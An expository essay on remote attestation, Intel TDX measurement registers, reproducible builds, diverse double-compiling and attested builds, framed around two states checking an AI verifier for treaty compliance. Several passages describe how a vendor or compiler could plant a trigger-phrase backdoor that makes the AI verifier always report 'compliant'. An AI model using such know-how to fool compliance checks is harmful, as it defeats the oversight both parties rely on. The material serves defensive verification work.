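# Reproducible builds and the size of the trusted computing base in AI inference software

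## What an attestation measurement proves

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of which software it has loaded. The evidence is a statement signed with a key held in the hardware, out of the operator's reach. The statement identifies the software by a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that anyone can compute from the software's bytes. The hash alone doesn't show what the software does, but if someone can connect it to source code, reviewers can read that code. Reproducible builds are one way to make the connection. If the same source code and tools always produce the same bytes, anyone can repeat the compilation and check the hash. How much the reviewers then have to read depends on the trusted computing base, which is every component whose failure or malice could break the security property at stake.

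The most demanding use of attestation is between parties who distrust each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, assuming that well-resourced states will try to evade the checks. One approach they discuss is a mutually trusted AI system that evaluates the other side's models and could answer complicated questions about them without either side seeing the other's secrets.

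Suppose two states, X and Y, adopt this idea. X's training records cannot leave X's data centre, so the AI verifier (the AI system both states rely on to check compliance) runs there, on a machine that X's staff power, cable and administer. It reads the records and sends Y one word, "compliant" or "non-compliant". Y fears that X has swapped the program for one that always answers "compliant", while X fears that the program, which Y helped to write, leaks secrets through the timing of its answers. Both states need to know what the machine is running, and neither trusts the other to report it truthfully.

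### Hardware, reports and roles

The hardware for this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter and whose contents the hardware can attest. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside a TEE. Intel sells the feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. According to the Linux kernel's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TDX protects the guest from the host and from physical attacks by isolating its processor state and encrypting its memory. Software called the TDX module, which the processor attests, sits between the host and the guest. In the two-state case, X's administrators control the host and the AI verifier runs in the guest.

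*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, names the parties in an attestation exchange. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, for instance with a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. A reference value provider supplies the hashes that the appraisal should find. The "verifier" here is a program that compares hashes and is unrelated to an AI verifier, so "appraiser" is a safer name for it.

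One entity can hold several of these roles, and how they are divided determines who has to trust whom. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to an appraiser, gets a signed result back and shows that result to relying parties. State Y would then see a result signed by somebody else's appraiser. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence itself and passes it to an appraiser, which may be a program on its own machine. Y would surely insist on the background-check model. Even if Y runs its own appraiser, it still depends on the endorser and on whoever supplies the reference values, and the same manufacturer often fills both roles.

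Y also needs to rule out an old report, recorded when X was behaving properly. Y's appraiser therefore sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that the machine must include in what it signs. If the signed report contains the nonce, the machine signed it after the nonce was generated. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the hashes inside the report may be much older than the signature. If the machine recorded a hash at boot and signs it hours later, the hash still describes what the machine loaded at boot.

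### How a register accumulates measurements

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or configuration that the hardware records as the system starts. A machine loads many components and the protected hardware has little memory, so it does not store the hashes one by one. It keeps a register that starts at zero and allows a single operation, called extension:

new value = H(old value || digest of the next component)

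After three components with digests d1, d2 and d3 are measured, the register holds H(H(H(0 || d1) || d2) || d3), where H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end.

TDX uses the hash function SHA-384, whose 384-bit outputs are too long to work with by hand, but a toy version can illustrate the behaviour. In this version, every digest is a two-digit number, and H means "write the two numbers side by side, divide by 97 and keep the remainder". Suppose the firmware has digest 41, the operating system kernel 17, and the inference engine (the program that loads a model's weights and computes its outputs) 52. The register starts at 00. The first extension gives 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. The second gives 4117, which is 42 × 97 + 43, so the register now holds 43. The third gives 4352, which is 44 × 97 + 84, so the final value is 84.

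If someone changes one byte of the kernel, a good hash function produces a new digest that bears no resemblance to the old one, say 60. The three original components could also load in a different order, with the engine before the kernel.

| What loads, in order | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 41, kernel 17, engine 52 | 41 | 43 | 84 |
| Firmware 41, altered kernel 60, engine 52 | 41 | 86 | 19 |
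| Firmware 41, engine 52, kernel 17 | 41 | 78 | 57 |

Because the toy register has only 97 possible values, a forger could quickly find, by trial and error, an extra component that brings it back to 84. The same search against SHA-384 would take about 2^384 attempts. Software can extend the register but cannot set it directly, so a malicious component whose digest has already been added has no practical way to restore the honest value.

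Attestation works only if each component is measured before it starts. Birkholz and colleagues describe the usual chain, in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can then measure applications. A tampered bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel, but its own digest would already be recorded where it couldn't change it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the appraiser can rely only on the endorser's statement about it.

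A single final value is easy to appraise when the whole boot sequence is known in advance, and hard otherwise. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), which specifies the security chip whose registers Intel imitated in TDX, therefore provides for a log of the individual measurements. The appraiser recomputes the final value from the log. If the result matches the signed register, the log is accurate, and the appraiser can judge each entry separately. The specification allows a platform to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Measurement therefore doesn't prevent X from booting whatever it likes, but it lets Y find out what X booted.

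TDX has two sorts of register. One of them, MRTD, holds the launch measurement, which Intel defines in its September 2025 specification of the TDX module. While the host assembles the guest's memory, the module hashes the address of each page the host adds and, in 256-byte chunks, the page's contents. Once the host declares the build final, the module rejects further additions and MRTD stays fixed. The loader may leave a page's initial contents unmeasured if code in the guest will wipe the page, so a reviewer also has to check the wiping code.

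Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero, and software inside the guest extends them as it runs. Since version 6.16, the Linux kernel (2025) has presented MRTD to programs in the guest as a read-only file and the four run-time registers as writable files. The launch measurement comes from the TDX module, which the guest cannot influence. The run-time registers hold whatever the guest's software put into them, so they are good evidence only if the launch measurement matches firmware that records measurements accurately. Because an inference engine and its weights load well after launch, much of what Y cares about will be in these run-time registers. Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX*, a page by a confidential-computing vendor, notes that AMD SEV has no such registers in hardware, so recording anything beyond the initial state takes more work in software.

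The TDX report contains all five registers, version numbers for the processor's and the module's security updates, the guest's configuration, and a field that the caller fills in. That field can carry Y's nonce. According to Intel, it will typically hold a public key, which Y can use to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the guest rather than at a program X runs in front of it. The processor seals the report with a key that only it can use, so at first only the same machine can check the report. A separate enclave checks it and signs the contents with its own key, whose certificate leads back to Intel.

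### From a report to trust

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) divides what a relying party can learn from an attestation report into three claims. Authenticity means that the TEE comes from the expected manufacturer and runs the expected workload. Integrity means that nobody has manipulated the firmware, bootloader, operating system or workload. The third claim covers part of the runtime configuration, such as the execution mode. Configuration matters because TDX guests can run in a debuggable mode that lets the host read and write their private memory. Unless Y's appraiser checks this setting, X could edit the AI verifier's memory at will even when the software and the launch measurement are exactly as agreed.

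The words "expected" and "manipulated" presuppose a standard, and the standard is the reference value. To get from a matching hash to what X and Y want, one has to grant five premises:

1. The hardware is genuine, works as designed and has kept its signing keys secret.
2. The report carries the digest d.
3. d is the digest of the binary B, the executable program.
4. B is the result of compiling the source code S, with nothing added.
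5. S does what X and Y agreed, and nothing else.

The conclusion needs all five, so Y can be no more confident of it than of the weakest.

Attestation supports only the claims that the hardware is genuine and that the report contains d. Even its support for the hardware claim depends partly on assumptions. A valid certificate chain shows that the manufacturer certified the key, but not that the chip matches its design. According to the transparency framework, there is no scalable way to check the match with the guarantees available for software. Attestation also assumes that nobody has extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, which are the opponents Y concerns.

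If we assume the hardware can be trusted, Y can show that d is the digest of B by recomputing it from a copy of B. Y lays out the memory pages as the loader would, follows the boot sequence, computes the registers and compares the result with d. This takes little computation, and it is close to conclusive because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-384 digest. But a vendor who keeps the binary secret may give Y only d, and then Y cannot do the check.

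Verifier Y can check that binary B was compiled from source code S by repeating the compilation and seeing whether it produces the same bytes. Otherwise, Y has to rely on a trustworthy signed record of the original compilation, which happened on a computer Y may never have seen. Inspecting B directly is a poor substitute, since hidden functions are much harder to find in machine code than in source code.

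Checking the premise about behaviour requires review, through people reading the code, automated tests, and formal proof where the code is small enough. Tests can at least probe whether the program does what X and Y agreed, but no number of successful tests can establish that it does nothing else. The premise can also fail because of an honest mistake. If the inference engine has a memory error and X feeds it a training record crafted to exploit that error, X can take over the program after it has started, and every register will still hold the approved values.

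With an AI verifier, a digest can also identify which weights the machine loaded, but the weights have no source text that someone could read to determine how the model will judge a case. For models that their owners fine-tune often, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* suggests certifying the architecture instead of the weights. That may be sensible for a chat service, but it would be useless to Y because the same architecture with new weights can return a different verdict.

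### The vendor who supplies the reference value

The gap between hash and source is easiest to see when the attacker is the software vendor. Suppose states X and Y hire a company to write the AI verifier. The company publishes clean source code, which both states review and find satisfactory. It then adds a few lines to its own copy that make the verifier answer "compliant" if a certain phrase appears in the training records. It compiles the altered code and publishes the digest of the result as the reference value for the release.

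X's machine loads the altered binary. The hardware is genuine and measures the binary correctly, and the report contains the resulting digest, a valid signature and a fresh nonce. Y's appraiser finds that the digest matches the published reference value and accepts the report. The source code that the states reviewed does what they agreed. The only false assumption is that the binary was built from that source, and no step in the procedure checks it.

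Poll and Meyer argue in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a February 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, that any vendor whose software the relying party trusts can mount this attack. Reference values are opaque and often come from a third party, and the people who depend on them can check their authenticity but cannot audit their provenance. A signature on the reference value does not help, because it proves that the value comes from the vendor, which is the attacker in this case. The talk's slides list the layers that a confidential virtual machine rests on, from the processor's microcode through firmware, bootloader and kernel up to the applications. Each layer may have a different vendor, so more than one company could mount the attack.

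Remote attestation has some value even without reproducible builds, so the talk's subtitle goes too far in calling it "worthless". In the case above, attestation still stops X from replacing the company's binary with one of its own. This narrows the parties who could have tampered with the software from everybody with access to the machine to the chip manufacturer and the software vendors. That is a real gain for a bank that rents a cloud server. It helps X and Y only if they can find a vendor that neither state could bribe or coerce, and such a vendor is hard to find when both states are major powers.

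Poll and Meyer also consider the remedy of compiling everything from source oneself. Whoever does this becomes the remaining vendor whom the others must trust. If Y compiles the AI verifier, Y can trust it, but X must now trust Y. The solution is to make the reference value a function of the source code that X and Y can each compute independently with the same result. Real systems fall short of this because some of the source is closed, timestamps and other stray inputs affect the compiled output, and, according to the FOSDEM slides, the evidence can differ from one boot to the next.

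### Whether a user could rebuild and review everything

In principle, a user who trusts no vendor can verify the last three premises independently. The user downloads the source code of the program and all its dependencies, including build scripts and compilers, and reads all of it for backdoors and vulnerabilities. The user then compiles the code, hashes the result and compares the hash with the one in the attestation report.

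Rebuilding the software to check a measurement takes time and expertise. The build may produce different bytes on each attempt, or need versions of libraries and tools that the user cannot obtain. Modern services also rely on their cloud provider for container platforms, databases and key management, so much of the code that handles the user's data is not the service's own, and rewriting all of it would be impractical.

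Relying on users to review the attested code has two further problems, even if they have unlimited patience. First, reviews miss things. People still find critical vulnerabilities in code, protocols and published standards many years after these went into use, and it is hard to establish what a large program does, or even just that it does no harm. Second, the code changes often. Cloud services commonly update every week, sometimes urgently to close a security hole, and an operator cannot delay a patch until every user has finished reading it. People who take these objections seriously tend to adopt a weaker goal, which is to keep a public record of all attested code so that an auditor can trace bad behaviour to whoever signed for the code. Code transparency services are based on this idea.

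The objections assume a commercial service with a great many users, none of whom can afford a review. X and Y are only two users, with state budgets and a strong motive to review the software closely. They are also under no commercial pressure to ship new features every week, so they could agree to leave the software unchanged for long periods, though they would have to live with any vulnerabilities found in the meantime. The argument from constant updates is therefore much weaker in their case.

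Accountability after the fact looks weaker for X and Y than in the cloud. A company caught by an auditor loses customers, but a state that cheated with a doctored binary may already have what it wanted by the time an auditor finds the trace. The limits of code review still apply fully to X and Y, perhaps more than to anyone else, because a skilled opponent can plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The more code reviewers have to read, the more likely they are to miss such a flaw.

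## Reproducible builds

If X and Y can each compile the AI verifier and get the same bytes, both can compute its reference value without relying on a vendor. Under the usual definition, from the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate every specified artifact bit for bit.

The build environment includes the compiler, the libraries and their versions, the configuration flags and any environment variables that the build reads. The definition has to hold all of this fixed because a newer compiler with better optimisations is likely to turn the same source into different bytes, as Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains. Publishers decide what counts as source, environment and artifact, so a publisher could list a compiler that exists only as a binary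 under "environment", and the build would still qualify. People at the project's 2025 summit were still debating the definition's wording, and Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* records a proposal that humans should be able to verify the inputs.

A hermetic build has no undeclared inputs, so it cannot download files or read libraries that its recipe doesn't list. It still isn't reproducible if it writes the current time into its output. A build that is not hermetic may be reproducible for a while by luck. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that in May 2026 a contributor noticed that Arch Linux's rebuild server listed the search tool grep as reproducible, while the contributor's own server did not. The build downloads translations from a remote site, and the translations had presumably changed.

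A developer can rerun a repeatable build on demand and get a working program, but the bits may differ between runs. That is enough to fix an old version, but it gives X and Y nothing to compare. A signed build's signature shows who released the binary and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not protect against the corrupt vendor described earlier.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

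Debian's release team keeps a list of the differences it expects between the machine that first built a package and one that rebuilds it. Debian's *Reproducible builds* names, among others, the clock, processor model, number of cores, amount of memory, kernel version and the order in which the disk lists files. A reproducible package must come out the same despite these differences.

Build dates seem to cause the most trouble. Holger Levsen has worked on the problem since 2014. A slide of common causes in his May 2026 talk, *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), lists "timestamps" six times before any other cause. The remedy is to leave the date out or set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable that holds a fixed time, usually that of the last change to the source. Tools that support it write this time instead of the current one.

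A program that lists a directory gets the files in whatever order the file system uses. If an archiving tool keeps that order, the archive differs from machine to machine. Sorting the names first removes the difference. To find programs that don't sort, the project maintains disorderfs, a file system that deliberately scrambles such details.

Compilers also write the path of the build directory into debugging information and error messages. Builders can agree on one directory, or use a compiler option that replaces the start of the path with a fixed string.

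In a parallel build, several cores compile parts of a program at once and finish in an unpredictable order. If a tool numbers the parts as they arrive, the output depends on timing. The tool should collect all the results and write them in a fixed order, or run the sensitive step on a single core. The number of cores can also end up in the output when a build copies its environment variables there.

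*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), which proposes running the build inside a TEE, adds uninitialised memory and embedded signatures to the list. The memory problem arises when a program reserves a block of memory, fills only part of it and saves the whole block to disk, including whatever the unfilled part already held. Setting the block to zero before filling it prevents this.

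Signatures are harder to reproduce. Typical signature algorithms use a random number, and making that number predictable may reveal the private key. A carefully designed deterministic scheme avoids this leak, but rebuilders still cannot produce the signature without the private key. The simplest solution is to compare the artifacts without signatures and attach the signatures afterwards. This fails when a signature is embedded deep inside the product, as with a signed bootloader in a phone's firmware image. In that case, the publisher can release the signature as a file, which rebuilders use as an input to the build.

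To illustrate several remedies, suppose the AI verifier consists of two compiled files, judge.o and parse.o. The build script writes the date, the build directory, and then the two files in the order the disk lists them.

| Remedies applied | X's output | Y's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 October, /home/x, parse.o, judge.o | 6 October, /srv/y, judge.o, parse.o |
| Date of last source change | 30 September, /home/x, parse.o, judge.o | 30 September, /srv/y, judge.o, parse.o |
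| Also an agreed directory | 30 September, /build, parse.o, judge.o | 30 September, /build, judge.o, parse.o |
| Also sorted files | 30 September, /build, judge.o, parse.o | 30 September, /build, judge.o, parse.o |

X and Y have equal hashes only in the last row. After the first two repairs, the hashes look as unrelated as they did at the start, so a developer cannot use them to judge how much work is left. For that, the project offers diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two artifacts layer by layer and shows where they differ.

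### How much software builds reproducibly

Debian has the longest record of testing for reproducibility. Its test servers build each package twice under deliberately varied conditions and compare the results. The table gives the packages that built but differed between the two builds, on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. The figures for finished releases come from Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites*, and those for forky, the next release, from the project's dashboards of October 2025 and June 2026.

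| Release | Source packages | Unreproducible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch (2017) | 24,719 | 1,514 | 6.1% |
| Buster (2019) | 28,398 | 1,390 | 4.9% |
| Bullseye (2021) | 30,855 | 844 | 2.7% |
| Bookworm (2023) | 34,291 | 695 | 2.0% |
| Trixie (2025) | 37,587 | 831 | 2.2% |
| Forky, October 2025 | 37,679 | 761 | 2.0% |
| Forky, June 2026 | about 38,200 | 1,256 | 3.3% |

The share of Debian packages that could not be built reproducibly fell by two thirds in six years, even as Debian grew by more than a third, and then stopped falling. Hugenroth and colleagues infer that the remaining packages are particularly difficult to make reproducible. The jump in 2026 does not necessarily mean that the software got worse, because the result also depends on how harsh the stress test is.

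Stress tests have a more basic limitation because they compare two builds made by the testers and don't check the file that Debian ships. Since 2024 a separate service, reproduce.debian.net, has rebuilt the shipped packages, using the build environment that Debian recorded for each. In Levsen's figures from May 2026 for 64-bit Intel and AMD, 97.2% of packages in forky and 95.6% in trixie were reproducible. Only 82.7% of trixie's security updates were reproducible, though there are few of them.

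In May 2026 Debian also made reproducibility a condition for entering "testing", the staging area for its next release. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The software that admits packages to testing now blocks new packages that the service cannot reproduce and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. In a follow-up, Gevers allowed exceptions on request. According to Levsen's slides, packages that were already unreproducible may stay for now. Forky will therefore ship with some unreproducible packages, and Levsen has suggested a goal of zero for the release after it.

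A reproducibility rate of 97% still leaves a problem for X and Y. Levsen shows a computer with 2,268 installed packages, of which 60 are not reproducible. If X and Y booted such a system inside a confidential virtual machine, the measurement would cover all of it, and neither state could recompute the expected value without using 60 binaries built by someone else. Their best option is to leave out most of the software, since an AI verifier has little need for things like a desktop environment.

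Until recently nobody knew whether high reproducibility rates were possible outside a strictly managed distribution. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested this on Nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix package manager. Nix treats each package as a function of its declared inputs and builds it in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else. The study rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the collection, taken about four months apart between July 2017 and April 2023, and compared each result with the binary that the Nix project had published at the time. The rebuilds took 14,296 hours.

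More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot were rebuilt successfully. In all but one snapshot, between 69% and 91% were also bit-for-bit identical, with the higher figures in later years. So even sandboxed builds with declared inputs are often repeatable but not reproducible, meaning they succeed again but produce different bytes. The exception was the snapshot from June 2020, when a change in pip, the Python package installer, cut the reproducible share of Python packages to 6%. By April 2023 that share was 98%, while the share for Haskell packages had stayed at around 60%.

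Malka and colleagues searched the differing files for four known causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the unreproducible packages, and all four causes together explained only 19.7%. Repairs often seem to happen by accident, since the researchers found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of the 100 repairs they sampled.

Software outside the distributions does much worse. For *It's Not Just Timestamps*, which Reproducible Builds summarised in February 2026, Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories containing a Dockerfile. A Dockerfile is a recipe for packing a program and its supporting files into a container image. Just 56% of the repositories produced an image, and only 2.7% of those images were reproducible without modification. Changing the build infrastructure raised that share by 18.6 percentage points.

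Python is the main language of AI software. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich et al.), one of the papers in the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, examined 12,180 popular Python releases. Two automatic rebuilding tools matched the published package byte for byte in 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When another program discounted differences it could prove harmless, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source matched. Discounting these differences helps someone hunting for malware in a public registry, but not an appraiser who compares measurements, since even a harmless difference changes the hash. X and Y would have to run their own rebuilt package instead of the published one.

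Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The July report also covers F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could build 83%, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% of the original set was still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. Two states that plan to recheck a binary years later should therefore archive every input, including the compiler, on the day of the first build.

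### Who does the rebuilding

Reproducibility protects users only if somebody repeats the build and compares the result with the binary in use. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary, under *Reproducible Build*, defines a "verified" reproducible build as one that an independent party has confirmed. Hugenroth and colleagues likewise think the security benefit appears only where independent builders keep checking the distributed artifacts.

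There aren't many such builders. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding servers for Debian and about five for Arch, and asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. In 2015 LWN described a Debian plan to pool results, in which several developers would each reproduce a package and sign the record of its build. Ten years later Malka and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the necessary infrastructure still did not exist. It would include signed checksums from each builder and package managers that check that builders agree before installing anything.

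Suppose a user consults n rebuilders and accepts a binary if at least k of them report a match. An attacker must control k rebuilders to make the user accept a binary that doesn't match its source, but only n − k + 1 to block one that does. With five rebuilders and a threshold of four, the first attack requires controlling four rebuilders and the second requires two.

X and Y are better placed than most users because each can rebuild the software itself. Here n and k are both 2, so neither state can deceive the other through the build, but either can block the AI verifier by falsely reporting a mismatch. They can settle such a dispute by repeating the build together on a machine they both chose. This doesn't work if the build isn't reproducible, because an honest mismatch would look just like a dishonest one. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* notes that it can take real work to establish that a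 difference is only a timestamp or a directory name.

The rebuilders also have to be independent in practice. Hugenroth and colleagues warn that rebuilders might share a weakness that users could not easily discover, such as the same backdoored processor firmware. X and Y could reduce this risk by building on processors from different manufacturers.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The SolarWinds attack is a well-known example of what a rebuild can catch. SolarWinds sold network-management software to companies and governments. In 2020, attackers took over its build server and used it to add code to software updates. Hugenroth and colleagues stress that the source repository did not change, so reviewing the source would not have revealed the added code. Investigators eventually found it by examining the build machines, after many customers had received the software.

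A clean machine compiling the same repository would have produced a binary without the added code, and its hash would have differed. That difference would have been evidence of tampering only if SolarWinds' builds normally matched. Customers could not have made the comparison because they did not have the source code, but SolarWinds could have, using a second server under separate administrators. In the two-state case, both sides hold the source, so an attack of this kind should fail against them.

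A subtler attack, discovered in 2024, targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. It allowed the attacker to compromise vulnerable servers running the remote-login program OpenSSH. Maintainers of projects like XZ often generate some build files by hand and add them to the release archive, which distributions then compile. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the XZ archive included a malicious file that was absent from the repository. Most of the hidden code was in the repository, disguised as test data, but it did nothing without the extra file.

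A reproducible build would have caught this if the source were taken to be the repository, but not if it were the release archive. A rebuild from the repository leaves out the malicious file, so its hash differs from that of the distributed binary. Rebuilders who start from the release archive all compile the malicious file and get the same backdoored binary, so their hashes match. *Definitions* accepts either the repository or the archive as source code.

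X and Y should therefore name an exact commit (a recorded state of the repository) and generate every other file from it themselves. For third-party code, someone first has to find the commit that matches each release. In *VCAligner*, Li and colleagues tried this for 2,984 popular Python packages. Version labels seemed to lead to the right commit for 85% of them, but an auditor would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits for the rest. Comparing file contents reduced this to fewer than 65,000. That is still a lot to check, but X and Y would need only the packages that the AI verifier uses.

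### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

All of these checks take the compiler for granted. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could plant a backdoor that appears in no source code at all. His example was the Unix login program, but the attack would work on the AI verifier in the same way:

1. The attacker edits the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler recognises the source of the AI verifier, it now adds code that makes the verdict "compliant" if a secret phrase appears. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this edit.
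2. The attacker makes another edit. Whenever the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both edits into the output.
3. The attacker compiles the edited source with a clean compiler and gets a corrupted compiler binary.
4. The attacker removes both edits from the source and distributes the corrupted binary as the official compiler.
5. A suspicious user reads the compiler's source, finds it clean and recompiles it. The only compiler available for this is the corrupted one, which recognises its own source and puts both edits into the new binary.

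A reproducible build doesn't expose the attack. If X and Y both use the corrupted compiler, they produce the same corrupted AI verifier, and the hashes match. The large rebuilding efforts have the same limitation. Malka and colleagues, for instance, took the compiler and the rest of each build environment from the Nix project's store of finished binaries. Their results show that the published compiler turns the source into the published program, but cannot show that the compiler is uncorrupted.

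The attacker has to identify the target in advance. An old compiler is therefore somewhat safer, since one released years before anyone wrote the AI verifier could hardly contain an edit aimed at that verifier. But it could contain an edit aimed at a common cryptographic library that the verifier also uses.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second, unrelated compiler T. Let A be the suspect compiler binary and S its source code, and write T(S) for the result of compiling S with T. The tester computes

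B1 = T(S), then B2 = B1(S), and checks whether B2 = A.

B1 will not have the same bytes as A, because T generates different machine code. But B1 should behave as S prescribes, so when it compiles S, its output, B2, should be identical to A, since an untampered A reproduces itself when it compiles S. If A contains Thompson's edits, B2 lacks them and the comparison fails.

T may have faults, as long as it contains no backdoor that S triggers. If it had the same backdoor as A, that backdoor would pass through B1 into B2, and the test would wrongly succeed. The compiler must also be deterministic, because otherwise B2 could differ from A even if A was built from S. The tester needs the compiler's source, so the test can't be used on the closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for its GPUs. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S to check it for malicious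 code.

Wheeler gave a formal proof and ran the test on four compilers, including GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. The test detected the corruption. A result applies only to the compiler version tested, so X and Y would have to repeat the test on the version they mean to use. The method suits two parties who distrust each other, because each can choose its own T. If both tests succeed, each party relies only on the compiler it chose.

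Bootstrappable builds avoid the inherited compiler. The builder starts from a seed program small enough for a person to check every byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, and continues until there is a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, announced that they had done this from a 357-byte seed that only converts hexadecimal digits into binary. The later steps build simple assemblers and small C compilers, then old versions of GCC, and then current ones. More than 22,000 packages depend on this chain.

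This approach assumes that people have reviewed the source of every tool in the chain, including some obscure code, and that the machine running the first steps has not been compromised. The Guix build also needed a running Linux kernel and a prebuilt interpreter to run the build steps. Both are far larger than the 357-byte seed, so the builder has to trust much more code than the seed alone.

Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds noted in February 2026, combines the two methods. His C compiler, pnut, can build itself and another small C compiler from human-readable source files using any standard Unix shell (the program that interprets typed commands). A shell is too large to check byte by byte, but independent programmers have written several. X could start from one shell and Y from another, and a backdoor would escape the comparison only if both shells contained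 it.

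## Attested builds and signed build records

Rebuilding can verify a binary only if the build produces the same bytes every time and the verifier has the source code. If either condition fails, X and Y need a record of the original build that both can trust. They could run the build inside a TEE, whose hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs. Hugenroth and colleagues call this an attestable build, and others call it an attested build. X and Y could also accept a signed record from an ordinary build service of its own work, which is easier to get but much weaker evidence.

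### Inside an attested build

The design of Hugenroth and colleagues has seven steps:

1. A host machine, which nobody has to trust, starts a fresh TEE from a public machine image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A small program in the image, the Enclave Client, opens a sandbox. Programs in the sandbox cannot reach the rest of the TEE.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, hashes them and passes the hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts one such hash and no more.
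4. The build starts. From here on, the design treats everything in the sandbox as hostile.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished binary.
6. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign a statement containing the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash.
7. The host publishes the statement in a transparency log and destroys the TEE.

Y then checks that the signature is valid, the image is a known builder, the source hash matches the code Y reviewed, and the last hash matches the binary Y received.

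The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because build scripts can run any code. Suppose X gives the builder a malicious repository M and wants a statement that names the reviewed source S. If the Enclave Client hashed the source after the build, M's build script could compile the backdoored program, delete M's files and put S in their place. Hashing the files before any of their code runs prevents this. The binary's hash can safely come from the hostile side, since Y compares it with the binary itself.

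M's script might instead attack the Enclave Client and overwrite the stored hash. The hardware would still sign, because the TEEs in question are not measured after boot and cannot run a second TEE inside them. The sandbox is a software substitute for that inner TEE, so its code has to be trusted too.

Kettle, a later system for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, has no inner sandbox yet. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists one as future work. Without it, a build script that takes over the virtual machine could probably obtain a signed statement naming an arbitrary source.

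Kettle does give Y a way to find out which measurement belongs to an honest builder. Its builder image is reproducible, so Y can rebuild it from public source and compute the measurement. This is far less work than reproducing everything that people compile with the builder. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder image reproducibly, but their prototype's image, which is 1,473 MiB and includes the compilers, is not yet verified.

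An attacker could also exploit the source hash. Git, the usual system for storing source code, identifies commits with SHA-1, and researchers have found practical ways to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could prepare such a pair, show reviewers the harmless file and give the builder the other. Arko and Asad reduce this risk by recording two linked Git hashes, and say that hashing every file with a stronger function would remove it. X and Y should use the stronger function from the start.

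### What the prototype built

Hugenroth and colleagues wrote their prototype in fewer than 5,000 lines of code and ran it on AWS Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's hardware signs the statements, so one company both hosts the build and vouches for it. The design would also work with AMD's or Intel's TEEs, but the researchers left that for future work.

They chose software that seemed hard to build. Five targets were packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, including the text editor Neovim and the network boot program iPXE. The others included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, XZ Utils and the cryptographic library libsodium. All built without changes to their source code. Moving a project from GitHub's build service typically required editing fewer than ten lines of configuration.

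The baseline for the timings was the same build in a sandbox on an ordinary server. The project rows cover the compile step alone.

| Build | Ordinary server | TEE, standard sandbox | TEE, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 82 min | 94 min | 134 min |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| Linux kernel, with GCC | 273 s | 279 s | 534 s |
| Neovim | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| iPXE | 53 s | 49 s | 196 s |

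Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds to each build. The standard sandbox made the whole set 14% slower. The hardened sandbox, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system, made it 62% slower according to the paper's detailed results, though the introduction gives a figure of up to 68%. Individual projects could slow down much more, as iPXE did. Some small builds ran faster in the TEE, probably because it keeps all files in memory. X and Y build rarely, so these delays wouldn't matter to them and they should use the hardened sandbox.

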